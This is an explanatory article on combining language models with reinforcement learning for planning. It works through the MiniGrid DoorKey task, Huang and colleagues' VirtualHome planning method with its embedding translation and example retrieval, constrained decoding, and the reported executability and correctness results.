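# Using language models as planners for reinforcement-learning agents

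## What a language model and reinforcement learning each bring to an acting agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. It tries actions in an environment, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes its behaviour to score higher. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Since about 2022, researchers have combined the two in simulated homes, grid games and robots, hoping that each makes up for what the other lacks. Text contains a lot of information about what people do and in what order, for example that keys open doors and that someone has to open the fridge before taking out the milk. An agent that starts with random behaviour lacks this knowledge. But a language model isn't trained by acting, so it doesn't learn from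 training whether a given step will work in a given room.

### The agent's loop

The agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or a line of text, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state (the full condition of the world at that moment) and returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. One action and the environment's response make up one environment step, the usual unit for counting an agent's experience. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action from what it observes. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's weights to make actions that led to reward more probable.

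The agent's aim is the total of the rewards still to come. Most methods shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, so that the total from now on is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through a case with γ = 0.99: a final reward of 1 that lies 15 steps away counts for 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86, and one that lies 17 steps away for 0.84, which gives the agent a mild reason to hurry. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward would count. A value function is an estimate of G: it puts a number on any situation, namely the total future reward to expect from there under a given policy. With a good one, the agent can judge its next action by the situation it leads to, even when the payoff itself is far off.

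Many tasks have a sparse reward, one that stays at zero until the task is done. Such a reward is easy to define, because the designer only has to recognise success, but it gives the agent nothing to learn from until it first succeeds. Many tasks also involve partial observation. In Murphy's maze example, the agent may see only what is in front of it, and the same view of a door can occur in several places that call for different actions. The agent then needs some memory of what it has seen and done.

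### DoorKey, and why chance seldom finishes it

DoorKey, a small game from a library called MiniGrid, has both features. The agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. In the 8×8 version, the outer walls enclose a 6×6 area, which another wall divides into two rooms. The agent and the key start in the first room, and the goal is in the second. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) describes their positions as changing at random from one episode (one attempt at the task) to the next. The agent sees a 7×7 patch of tiles but cannot see through walls or closed doors, so the goal stays hidden until the door is open.

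Minigrid's *Door Key* page lists seven actions: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which unlocks the door) and done. Drop and done have no use in this task. The agent receives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit) for success and zero for everything else, including picking up the key and opening the door. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) calculates the reward for one layout of the 8×8 game, where the limit is 640 steps, as 0.9747 for the direct route of 18 steps and 0.9606 for a longer route of 28 steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the starting position is therefore worth about 0.82 to an agent that follows the direct route, and far less to one that acts at random.

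Suppose the agent picks among the seven actions at random. The chance that its first 18 actions follow the direct route is 1 in 7¹⁸, or about 1 in 1.6 quadrillion, but many longer routes also reach the goal, and the agent has 640 steps to find one. A better estimate uses the actions that every route requires. Each room has about 15 floor tiles, and the agent can face four ways on each, which makes about 60 combinations of position and direction. To pick up the key, the agent must stand on one of at most four tiles beside it, face it and choose "pick up". This happens on roughly 4/60 × 1/7 of steps, or one in 105. To unlock the door, it must stand on the one tile in front of it, face it and choose "toggle", which happens on about one step in 420. Together these take about 525 of the 640 steps on average, and the agent must still go through the doorway and find a single square in the next room,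 so most episodes end before it reaches the goal. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it treats every combination of position and direction as equally likely, while an agent moving at random tends to stay near where it started.

By the same calculation, the chance of unlocking the door falls quickly as the grid grows. It is 1 in 84 per step in the 5×5 version, where each room has about three tiles, and about 1 in 2,500 in the 16×16 version.

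Experiments with real learners support this. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, trained agents on only the sparse reward with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small updates). After 3,000 episodes, the agents succeeded 99.8% of the time on the 5×5 grid and 2.3% of the time on the 8×8 grid, averaged over ten runs. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, trained another standard algorithm, DQN, for 10 million environment steps on the 8×8 game, and it never reached 80% success in three runs. DreamerV3, which learns a model of the environment and practises inside it, reached 80% in 400,000 steps on average. So reinforcement learning alone can solve DoorKey, but it takes hundreds of thousands of steps to learn a task that can be completed in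 18.

Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) point out in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* that human players come to a new video game already knowing that keys open doors and that snakes may be enemies, and that they explore much less effectively when an experimenter removes those familiar meanings from the game. Researchers hope to get this kind of knowledge from a language model.

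### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce sentences, a program repeatedly draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities can also be used to score a phrase the model didn't generate. If the model gives "open" a probability of 0.2 after some text, and then gives "fridge" 0.5 after "open", the phrase "open fridge" scores 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Long phrases score low just because they are long, so researchers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead.

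A high score means that a phrase is likely in text of this sort, not that the agent can do what it describes at that moment. Tying a model's words to what is present and possible in a particular environment is called grounding. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) attribute the lack of grounding to training, in which the model learns to predict words but cannot intervene in a world to find out what causes what, and does not learn from the results of its own actions.

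The prompt is the text that a user gives the model. It may be a bare instruction, or it may include examples for the model to imitate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that lists English words with their French equivalents and ends after "cheese"; the model may then supply "fromage". For planning, the prompt usually shows a household task and its steps, then names a new task. Prompting does not change the model's weights, so researchers call a pretrained model used this way a frozen model.

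Comparing two phrases takes a different tool. A sentence encoder, a kind of language model that reads text without continuing it, turns a phrase into a list of some hundreds of numbers, the phrase's embedding. Its training places phrases of similar meaning close together. Cosine similarity measures how close two embeddings are by the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the products, and the bottom divides out their lengths. The result is 1 for lists that point the same way and 0 for lists at right angles. For example, if "open TV" has the made-up embedding (3, 4) and "switch on TV" has (4, 3), their similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. If "walk to bedroom" has (4, −3), its similarity to "open TV" is 0. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, used this measure to replace a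 model's free wording with the nearest command that their simulated home accepted. The measure compares only meanings, so a perfect match for "switch on TV" is no evidence that the room contains a television.

### Three levels of action

"Make breakfast" is a task, and "open fridge" is a mid-level step towards it. Motor control is the level below, the stream of joint movements or forces by which an arm reaches the handle and pulls. Huang and colleagues had a person supply the task and the simulator handle motor control, and used the language model for the steps in between. These steps are a natural place to start because written instructions mostly describe action at this level. Splitting a task into named steps is older than large language models. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) traces it to the "policy sketches" of Andreas, Klein and Levine, which are short lists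 of the subtasks that make up a task.

The boundary between levels depends on the environment. In DoorKey, "get the key" is a subgoal, an intermediate goal within the task, and "pick up" is a single action that always works if the key is in front of the agent. For a robot, picking up a key is a skill, a short named behaviour that somebody has to build or train.

Language models have since been used for the lowest level of control too, though they are slow at it. In September 2026 the Galbot Team, in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra output numerical robot commands directly. A 30-second run of simulated locomotion took 250 calls to the model at about 40 seconds each, or more than two and three-quarter hours in total, with the physics paused during each call. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) ranks the same model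 first among 43 entries on the simulation board of RoboDojo, a robot-manipulation benchmark, with an average success rate of 22.48%. On tasks that demand precision, its success rate was 4%, against 16.75% for DM0.5, the robot policy in second place. The Galbot Team also tried a division of labour closer to the original one. The language model corrected the target and prepared the contact, then a learned robot policy took over, and this succeeded in 48% of trials on a subset of RoboDojo.

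### The environments that recur

Most of the research uses a handful of simulated worlds.

- VirtualHome simulates a household in which a character carries out lists of verb-and-object steps, built from 42 basic actions such as "walk" and "open".
- MiniGrid is a collection of small two-dimensional grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes, DoorKey among them.
- BabyAI adds written instructions to MiniGrid's worlds, such as going to a red ball, and Minigrid now includes it.
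- Crafter is a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, with no single task but a tree of achievements, some of which depend on others.
- ALFWorld is a text game of household chores, matched to the same chores in a three-dimensional simulated home.

### Where a language model can enter the loop

Surveys classify the roles of language models differently. Cao and colleagues (2024) sort them into information processors, reward designers, decision-makers and generators, a scheme that *MIRA* (2026) adopts. Van Duijn and colleagues add that a model can stand in for the environment and compute the next state. Four uses matter most for an agent that has to act in an environment someone else built, and they differ sharply in what they require of that environment.

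The language model can propose the steps. It then needs a list of admissible actions (the action phrases the environment accepts) and a way to carry out each one, such as the simulator in VirtualHome or a library of skills on a robot. No reward is necessary because nothing is learning. For the model to revise its plan when a step fails, the environment must also report the failure in words.

Alternatively, the model can set goals or rewards for an agent that learns by ordinary reinforcement learning. Du and colleagues prompt a language model with the agent's available actions and a description of its situation, and reward the agent when it does something close to what the model suggested. This requires one captioner to describe the situation in words and another to describe what the agent has just done. Captioners are easy to build in a simulator, where the program already holds the facts.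 A robot needs a vision system to produce the captions, and captioning errors become errors in the reward. Wang and colleagues have the model write the reward as a short piece of code, so the environment must expose facts such as the agent's position and what it is carrying.

A language model can also be the policy. Carta and colleagues prompt the model with the goal, the possible actions and a text description of the agent's view, then compute the probability of each action phrase from the probabilities of its tokens. Their version of BabyAI has six commands, so the model scores six phrases at each environment step. To improve by reinforcement learning, the model needs a reward from the environment and a great many steps.

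Finally, the model can write the policy as a program. Zhang and colleagues let a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs software by itself, read the environment's source code, which specifies how every action changes the state and what earns a reward. This is a demanding requirement, because a game has source code but a real kitchen does not. The finished program chooses actions from the same observations as any other agent, without calling the language model again.

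## Getting a plan from a frozen language model

Of the ways to use a language model as a planner, having it propose the steps requires the least from the environment. Huang and colleagues did this with two frozen models. Given the name of a task, such as "get glass of milk", a planning model writes the steps. For this they mainly used OpenAI's GPT-3 and its code-trained relative Codex. A smaller translation model then turns each step into one that the VirtualHome simulator can try to run.

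VirtualHome writes each step as an action in square brackets, an object in angle brackets and a number that tells identical objects apart. For example, [OPEN] ⟨fridge⟩ (1) opens fridge number one. Language models work best on ordinary English, so Huang and colleagues wrote an English template for each of the simulator's 42 actions, such as "open ⟨object⟩" or "put ⟨object⟩ on ⟨object⟩". A conventional program converts between the two forms, so both models handle only the English.

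The method also draws on ActivityPrograms, a collection of household tasks for which crowd workers wrote step-by-step plans in VirtualHome. The collection contains 292 distinct task names. Huang and colleagues set aside 88 at random for testing and kept the other 204 as solved examples.

### The baseline: one example and several tries

The simplest version gives the planning model one solved task, followed by the name of the new one. With a made-up example, the prompt looks like this:

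```
Task: Turn off lamp
Step 1: Walk to bedroom
Step 2: Find lamp
Step 3: Switch off lamp

Task: Get glass of milk
```

The model continues the text, and the example makes it likely that it continues with numbered steps. Because the tokens come from random draws, every run can give a different plan. Huang and colleagues drew k plans and kept the one with the highest mean log-probability. For a text X of n tokens, this is

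P(X) = (1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(xₙ)]

where each p is the probability that the model gave a token after the prompt and all earlier tokens. P is zero if the model was certain of every token and negative otherwise. Raising e to the power P gives back a typical token probability, so P = −0.69 means that the tokens had a probability of about one half on average (a geometric mean). Without the division by n, the choice would lean towards plans that leave out steps.

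### Why free text fails

Plans obtained in this way often read well and still do not run. Huang and colleagues give three reasons why a step may not correspond to any action:

- It doesn't fit a template. "I first walk to the bedroom" isn't of the form "walk to ⟨place⟩".
- It contains words that the simulator doesn't know. In "microwave the chocolate milk", neither the verb "microwave" nor the object "chocolate milk" has a counterpart.
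- Its wording is ambiguous. "Open TV" should be "switch on TV".

A programmer could write rules for the first kind of failure, such as one that deletes "I first". Rules for the others would have to cover every way people talk about housework, so the method uses a second language model instead.

### Translating a step

The translation needs a complete list of the steps the simulator accepts. Huang and colleagues built one by combining each action with every object it allows, which gave 47,522 admissible steps in English. Their translation model was Sentence-RoBERTa, a sentence encoder of the kind described above. It computes a vector for each token in a phrase and averages these vectors to get the phrase's embedding.

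C(â, a) is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a proposed phrase â (the hat marks it as free text) and an admissible step a. The translation of â is the admissible step with the highest C. The embeddings of the 47,522 admissible steps never change, so a program can compute them once and store them. After that, translating a phrase takes little compute, with one run of the small encoder and 47,522 dot products of short vectors.

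Translation always returns the nearest valid phrase, however poor the match. If the simulator has no step for heating milk, "microwave the chocolate milk" might become "grab milk". Translation alone therefore guarantees only that the phrase is valid.

### Generating one step at a time

Huang and colleagues give two reasons not to have the planning model write the whole plan before translating it into admissible steps. A line may combine several actions, in which case no single admissible step can replace it. Each later line also continues from the model's own wording, so one bad line can cause errors in the rest.

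Their solution is to alternate. The planning model samples k phrases for the next step only, and the program scores each admissible step a by

score(a) = max over the k samples â of [ C(â, a) + β × P(â) ]

The program then adds the highest-scoring step to the prompt in place of the model's own words. For example, if the program replaces "Open refrigerator" with "Open fridge", the prompt now contains "fridge", which makes the model more likely to use that word in later steps.

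The weight β sets how much the planning model's probabilities count relative to the closeness of the match. Without the probability term, an unlikely sample could be chosen just because it matches an admissible phrase. For instance, "Sleep" is an admissible step, so it would have a similarity of 1 if it turned up among the samples.

Because P(â) is the same for every a, a planner can find the nearest admissible step for each sample and then compare k numbers, instead of computing the full score for all k × 47,522 pairs. With k = 1, P does not affect which step is chosen.

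Two rules end the plan early:

- More than half of the samples for a step are empty, meaning that the model mostly produced no further step.
- The best score is below a threshold ε. The purpose of this rule is to stop when the model proposes something outside the agent's abilities, instead of mapping it to a wrong action.

There is also a cap on the number of steps. The paper's pseudocode adds the winning step to the plan before it tests the stopping rules, so a literal implementation leaves the rejected step in the plan. The rules should be tested before the step is added.

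The search is greedy. It takes the best next step each time and never goes back, so a poor step stays in the prompt and influences every later step.

### Choosing the example

The solved task in the prompt can influence the steps of a plan as well as its format. One of the fixed examples in the paper is "Read book", in which the character goes to the home office, finds and grabs a novel, then finds a chair, sits down and reads. The baseline's sample plan for "Take jacket off" follows nearly the same steps. The character goes to the home office, finds and grabs the jacket, finds a chair, sits down, and takes the jacket off.

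Huang and colleagues describe another problem, using the task "ordering pizza". A language model may well propose searching for a pizza shop and clicking on the checkout, which is sensible in real life but impossible in VirtualHome. The closest a person could get in the simulator was to walk to the computer, switch it on and type. Including an example plan for a related task in the prompt shows the model what a plan looks like in VirtualHome.

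The repair uses the translation model again. The program embeds the name of the new task Q and the names of all 204 solved tasks, and picks the solved task T whose name is nearest:

T* = the T with the highest C(T, Q)

That task and its plan become the example in the prompt. For "Apply lotion" the method chose "Shave".

The method chooses an example by task name alone, so it can still pick an unhelpful plan. Five of the printed plans from the full method, including those for "Put on your shoes" and "Pick up toys", consist of the same four steps: find the object, turn to it, point at it and wash it. Some human plans in the collection also begin this way, so the model probably copied the steps from a retrieved example that did the same. Anyone who rebuilds the method should read the examples first, because one odd plan can spoil the results for every task with a similar name.

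Put together, the full method runs as follows.

1. Embed all admissible steps and all solved task names, and store the results.
2. Find the solved task whose name is nearest to the new one. Build the prompt from that task, its plan and the new task's name.
3. Sample k phrases for the next step, stopping each at the end of the line.
4. If more than half are empty, end the plan.
5. Find the nearest admissible step for each phrase, and add β times the phrase's mean log-probability to the similarity.
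6. If the best score is below ε, end the plan. Otherwise append the winning step to the prompt and to the plan, and return to step 3 unless the plan has reached its maximum length.
7. Convert the finished plan to the simulator's notation and run it once.

### One step of "get a glass of milk"

"Get glass of milk" is one of the 88 test tasks. Suppose the plan so far is "walk to kitchen" and "walk to fridge", k is 2 and β is 0.3. The similarities and probabilities below are invented.

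The planning model produces "Get the milk out of the fridge" and "Open refrigerator". Suppose it gave "Open" a probability of 0.30 and "refrigerator" 0.67. The logarithms are −1.20 and −0.40, so their mean is −0.80. The longer phrase has a mean of −0.40, so it is the more probable of the two by this measure. Two admissible steps are similar to these phrases.

| Sampled phrase | β × mean log-probability | Similarity to "grab milk" | Similarity to "open fridge" | Score for "grab milk" | Score for "open fridge" |
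|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Get the milk out of the fridge" | 0.3 × −0.40 = −0.12 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| "Open refrigerator" | 0.3 × −0.80 = −0.24 | 0.45 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.69 |

The score of an admissible step is the higher of its two results, 0.62 for "grab milk" and 0.69 for "open fridge". The program appends "Open fridge" to the prompt, and the next round starts from there.

This happens to be the right choice, because VirtualHome doesn't let a character take milk from a closed fridge, but the calculation doesn't take into account whether the fridge is closed. "Open refrigerator" scored highest because it closely paraphrases an admissible step, while the longer phrase combines two actions. With β above 0.475, the program would choose "grab milk", which fails. If ten samples had included a stray "Sleep" with a probability of 0.05, its perfect match would have scored 1 + 0.3 ×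 −3.0 = 0.1, so the second term does filter out stray samples like that.

### Realistic settings

The paper's appendix lists the values that Huang and colleagues tried.

| Setting | What it does | Values |
|---|---|---|
| k | Number of phrases sampled per step | 1, 10 |
| β | Weight of the mean log-probability | 0.3 |
| ε | Score below which the plan ends | 0, 0.4, 0.8 |
| Temperature | Below 1, makes likely tokens likelier still | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 |
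| Frequency penalty (OpenAI models) | Lowers a token's chances the more often it has appeared | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 |
| Presence penalty (OpenAI models) | Lowers a token's chances if it has appeared at all | 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 |

For an OpenAI model, these values make 216 combinations. Open models had a single repetition penalty instead, between 1.0 and 1.8. Huang and colleagues warn in the notes to their released code that language models are very sensitive to sampling settings, which may need tuning for each model.

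The threshold ε applies to the combined score, not to the similarity alone. With β = 0.3, a phrase that matches an admissible step perfectly scores 1 + 0.3 × P. At ε = 0.8, the plan therefore ends if P is below −0.67 for every sample, which corresponds to a typical token probability under about 51%, even if the match is exact. In the worked step, this setting would have ended the plan with the fridge still closed. At ε = 0.4, a perfect match is accepted down to a typical probability of about 14%. Sensible starting values, from the middle of the ranges, are ε = 0.4, a temperature of 0.3 and k = 10.

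A threshold on the similarity alone is easier to reason about. *InquiTree* (2026), a text game in which AI agents explore research questions from published papers, uses the same cosine matching to turn an agent's free text into a valid move. It accepts the nearest move only if the similarity reaches a threshold. Otherwise the agent stays where it is and can try again, whereas in the household method a low score ends the plan.

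### In what sense this is zero-shot

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, defines the usual terms for prompting a model without changing its weights. In the zero-shot setting, the model receives only an instruction in natural language. In the one-shot setting, it also receives one demonstration, and in the few-shot setting it receives a few.

By these definitions, the household method is one-shot, since every prompt contains a solved task. Huang and colleagues use "zero-shot" to mean that they don't train either model on VirtualHome or on household plans. The title is fair in that sense, but it can mislead readers about what the method needs. The final version picks its example from 204 tasks that people solved in the same simulator, with the same actions and object names. Huang and colleagues call this weak supervision.

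The held-out tasks may also be less new than they seem. The 88 test names include both "Take shoes off" and "Tale off shoes", and both "Brush teeth" and "Wash teeth". If the collection counts near-duplicates like these as separate tasks, a random split will have left some test tasks with a near-duplicate among the other 204, which retrieval by name is well suited to finding.

The rest of the method works without a collection of example plans. On their project page, Huang and colleagues describe example selection as an option for when a dataset or "a handful of examples" is available. Otherwise, a builder can write one plan by hand and use it for every task. The method does need the list of admissible steps, however. The released code keeps the list and the examples in separate files, and a user can replace both to move to another domain.

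### One attempt and no feedback

Huang and colleagues ran each plan only once, whichever version produced it, because they thought running plans until one worked would amount to extracting privileged information from the environment. This is stricter than the practice in code generation, where Codex's developers had sampled many programs and kept the one that passed the most tests. Huang and colleagues also sampled several phrases, but they chose among them using only the two language models.

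If a method produces a runnable plan 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten plans will run is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. An experimenter who used the simulator to choose a plan that runs from every ten attempts could therefore report 89% without the model being any better at planning housework. The simulator would show only that the chosen plan ran, not that it accomplished the task.

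The model also receives no description of the room and no message when a step fails. Huang and colleagues compare this to how people wrote the plans in VirtualHome's collection, by imagining a home without seeing one. This keeps outside information from affecting the measurement, but it limits the tasks. The model's plans assume only one object of each kind, so they cannot handle a task such as stacking two plates beside a cup.

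The rule does not hold strictly. The list of 47,522 steps already contains a good deal of information about what the simulator allows. Huang and colleagues also chose the settings for each method, including the baseline, by ranking complete runs on executability (the share of plans that run) and overlap with human-written plans. Each run had one attempt per task, but the reported run is the best of many, so feedback from the simulator did influence the result through the choice of settings.

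The ban on feedback has little benefit for a working agent, which can respond to an error message just as a person who finds the fridge closed can open it. The restriction suits an experiment that tests what knowledge a language model already contains, and it provides a baseline for measuring the value of feedback in later work. In that experiment, the three repairs made far more plans runnable, but human judges rated the translated plans as less correct than the free-text ones.

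### When the actions fit in the prompt

DoorKey has seven actions where VirtualHome has 47,522 steps. A prompt can list all of them, and most of the choices above become simpler.

The most important choice is the level of action at which the model plans. The subgoal list "get the key, unlock the door, go to the goal" is correct for every layout of the game, so a model can write it without seeing the layout, but the builder must then supply a controller that carries out each subgoal. A list of single moves written in advance cannot work, because the positions of the key and the door change between episodes. A model that chooses among the seven actions therefore needs a new description of the situation before each one.

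Translation by embedding is unnecessary and could select the wrong action, because sentence encoders tend to place phrases that occur in similar contexts close together, such as "turn left" and "turn right". Listing the valid actions in the prompt is safer. *ESI-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning in simulated three-dimensional rooms, gives the model the whole list along with the task, the current view and the history, and instructs it to choose exactly one action. If the reply is invalid, the program prompts the model once more. It is also better for the model to answer with an action's name than with its ID number. *MemCtrl* (2026), which used a multimodal model to control a simulated household agent, got significantly more valid actions after switching from ID numbers to names.

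A program can also make invalid answers impossible through constrained decoding, which sets the probability of every token that cannot lead to a listed option to zero and rescales the rest. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that this cannot lower the probability of the right answer, provided that the right answer is among the options and the prompt stays the same. In their experiments with open models, mainly on letter puzzles with some mathematics, ruling out invalid answers raised accuracy by up to 17.4%, but the size of the gain may not carry over to choosing actions. The researchers also found that models do worse when they have to reason inside a rigid format. It is better to let the model reason freely and constrain only the final answer, which took fewer than 15 extra tokens.

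*AdapTrack* (2025) describes a problem with this technique, using the names of programming functions as examples. The same error can occur in DoorKey. Suppose the agent stands at the locked door with the key, and the model gives "turn key" a probability of 60%, "toggle" 35%, and "turn left" and "turn right" 5% together. "Turn key" is not on the list. A program that masks one token at a time still ranks "turn" as the most likely first word, at 65%, and then allows only "left" or "right", so the agent turns in place. If the program compares whole options instead, it discards "turn key" and rescales the remaining 40%, which gives "toggle" 87.5%. The proof by Nguyen and colleagues still holds, since "toggle" never falls below its original 35%, but a wrong option that shares its first word with an invalid one can overtake it.

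With so few actions, the builder can fix this by comparing the probabilities of the complete names, or by using names that begin differently, such as "left" and "right" in *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (2026). The prompt should explain "toggle", which is an unusual word for unlocking a door. The builder can also leave out the useless "drop" and "done", which reduces the list to five.

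Comparing complete names also removes the need to draw samples, so k, β and ε are no longer needed. The frequency and presence penalties should be zero, because a good route through DoorKey repeats "forward" many times. One fixed example is enough, as there is only one kind of task. It should show decisions in several positions, since a model that copied the plan for reading a book could also copy a single route to the key. The stopping rules are unnecessary too, because the game ends at the goal or at the step limit. A list of subgoals still needs an explicit "finished" option.

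None of this ensures that the chosen action is good. *ASK in the Dark* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) had two small frozen language models play the 8×8 game alone for 100 episodes. The 2-billion-parameter model never reached the goal, and the 4-billion-parameter model reached it in 62% of episodes. A small policy trained for 2 million environment steps reached it in 89%.

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a much better result in *Can Jev be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?*. Jev, a frozen model made by the company TypeSafe AI, doesn't write text. It takes a description and a list of options and returns a probability for each option in a single pass. Choosing among the seven actions, it solved all 50 layouts of the 8×8 game. But its input was detailed, with a structured description of the scene, the rules of the task and a memory of the map seen so far. Jev needed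 17.2 steps on average when the description also included candidate routes and distances, and 25.6 without them. In FourRooms, a larger MiniGrid maze, removing the same hints cut its success rate from 96% to 40%. When the list of actions is short, describing the situation deserves more of the builder's effort than matching words to moves.

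## What Huang et al. found in a simulated household

Huang and colleagues tested their method by generating a plan for each of the 88 held-out tasks and running it in all seven of VirtualHome's simulated homes. They compared the full method with the untranslated baseline. They also tested smaller models, a version of GPT-3 that they had trained on solved tasks, and plans that crowd workers had written for the same tasks.

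### How to score a plan

The simulator can measure executability by itself, since a plan either runs to the end or breaks one of the simulator's rules. But a plan that makes the agent wander around the house runs to the end and achieves nothing, while a sensible plan written by a person can fail to run because it leaves out an obvious step, such as opening the fridge.

Huang and colleagues therefore also measured correctness, the share of plans that people think would accomplish the task. For each model, ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, answered yes or no to whether the plan for each task would accomplish it. Correctness is hard to check automatically because tasks such as "Entertain" and "Decorate it" have no single end state.

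Human ratings were too costly for every comparison, so the rest rely on a stand-in, the overlap with a human-written plan. It uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of steps that occurs in both plans in the same order, with other steps allowed in between:

overlap = steps in the longest common subsequence ÷ steps in the longer plan

For "Go to sleep", the crowd worker's plan has seven steps: walk to the bedroom, walk to the bed, find it, turn to it, look at it, sit on it, sleep. The full method with GPT-3 produced four: walk to the bedroom, walk to the bed, lie on it, sleep. Three steps match, so the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43, although nothing is wrong with the shorter plan. When Huang and colleagues compared different people's plans for the same task, the highest overlap was 0.489, which is a more realistic ceiling than 1. Most tasks have only one human plan to compare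 with.

### The main results

The table shows the most informative rows. The number after each model's name is its number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) in billions, and the number in brackets is the standard error across the ten judges.

| Planner | Executable | Overlap | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 1.5B, plain | 39.4% | 7.8% | 29.3% (5.3) |
| GPT-3 13B, plain | 25.9% | 13.4% | 49.4% (8.1) |
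| Codex 12B, plain | 18.1% | 17.0% | 64.9% (5.4) |
| GPT-3 175B, plain | 7.8% | 17.8% | 77.9% (6.4) |
| Codex 12B, full method | 78.6% | 24.7% | 54.9% (5.9) |
| GPT-3 175B, full method | 73.1% | 24.1% | 66.1% (8.4) |
| GPT-3 13B, trained on solved tasks | 66.1% | 34.1% | 64.9% (6.0) |
| Crowd workers | 100% | – | 70.1% (5.4) |

Judges approved the largest plain model's plans more often than human-written plans, but only about one in thirteen of the model's plans ran. With the repairs, 450 of the 616 combinations ran, and approval fell by 12 percentage points. Codex showed the same pattern, with approval falling by 10 points.

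This is a good trade for an agent that has to act, because a plan is useful only if it both runs and does the job. Only 7.8% of plain GPT-3's plans run, so at most 7.8% can do both. With the full method, 73.1% run and 66.1% of the ratings are positive, so at least 39.2% of cases must meet both conditions. For Codex, the same calculation gives at most 18% before the repairs and at least 33% after them. Huang and colleagues also measured the combined share directly, counting a plan as correct if at least seven of the ten judges approved. Human plans passed both tests on 65.9% of tasks, far more than any model's plans did.

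After the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 was trained on solved tasks, its executability rose from 25.9% to 66.1% and its correctness from 49.4% to 64.9%. So making plans more executable doesn't have to make them less correct. The full method's loss of correctness seems to come from how it corrects a frozen model.

Ranking the plain models by executability alone would also be misleading. GPT-2 scores five times higher than the largest GPT-3 on this measure, but Huang and colleagues found that most of the small models' executable plans ignored the task and repeated the example from the prompt, which runs because it is a human-written VirtualHome program. GPT-2's low overlap and correctness scores reflect this copying. The largest model occasionally does the same. Given the task "Walk to room", plain GPT-3 175B copied the example about fetching a novel and sitting down to read it.

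### What each repair contributed

Huang and colleagues removed the three repairs one at a time and measured executability again.

| Version | Codex 12B | GPT-3 175B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 78.6% | 73.1% |
| Without translation into admissible steps | 31.5% | 36.0% |
| Without choosing a similar example | 50.9% | 60.8% |
| Without correcting each step before the next | 55.2% | 40.1% |

Translation matters most for both models. For GPT-3, correcting each step before generating the next matters almost as much, which fits the worry that one badly worded step spoils those after it. The choice of example also has a large effect. Even without translation, GPT-3's plans ran 36.0% of the time, against 7.8% for the baseline, probably because an example from a related task shows the model which words VirtualHome uses.

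The overlap scores in this experiment all lie between 22.5% and 25.0%, too close to distinguish the versions. Human judges did not rate the reduced versions, so it is unknown which repair lowers correctness the most.

The choice of translation model made little difference as long as it was a sentence encoder. Four encoders with 110 to 340 million parameters gave executability between 68% and 79%, and the larger ones were not consistently better. GloVe, an older technique that gives each word the same vector in every context, reached only 47%.

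The repairs shortened GPT-3's plans from 9.7 steps on average to 7.4, and shorter plans have fewer steps that can fail. But if every step succeeds independently with the same probability, most of the gain in executability comes from better steps. The baseline's 7.8% implies a success rate of about 77% per step, and at that rate 7.4-step plans would run about 14% of the time. The repaired plans ran 73% of the time, which requires about 96% per step.

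In another test, the prompt also contained written directions for the task, such as walking to the home office, turning on the light and grabbing a book. Codex's overlap rose from 24.7% to 32.9%, while its executability stayed at 78.6%. Some of the low overlap therefore reflects the many ways of doing a chore rather than an inability to plan one. VirtualHome's creators had reported 34.0% overlap for a network trained on their own data, though probably with a different split of the tasks.

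### Where the correctness went

Huang and colleagues found two main causes for the drop. The translation model handles compound steps such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste" badly, and the method ends some plans too early. The researchers attribute the early endings partly to VirtualHome, which lacks some of the actions and objects the tasks need, so sometimes no admissible step is similar enough to the generated one.

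The printed sample plans show that VirtualHome is only part of the explanation. For "Take shoes off", the full method's plan ended after walking to the shoes and finding them, although "take off" is one of the 42 actions and the crowd worker's plan includes it. For "Wash dirty dishes", its plan ended after turning on the tap and picking up a plate, although "scrub" and "rinse" were available. The threshold, the sampling or the planning model caused these failures.

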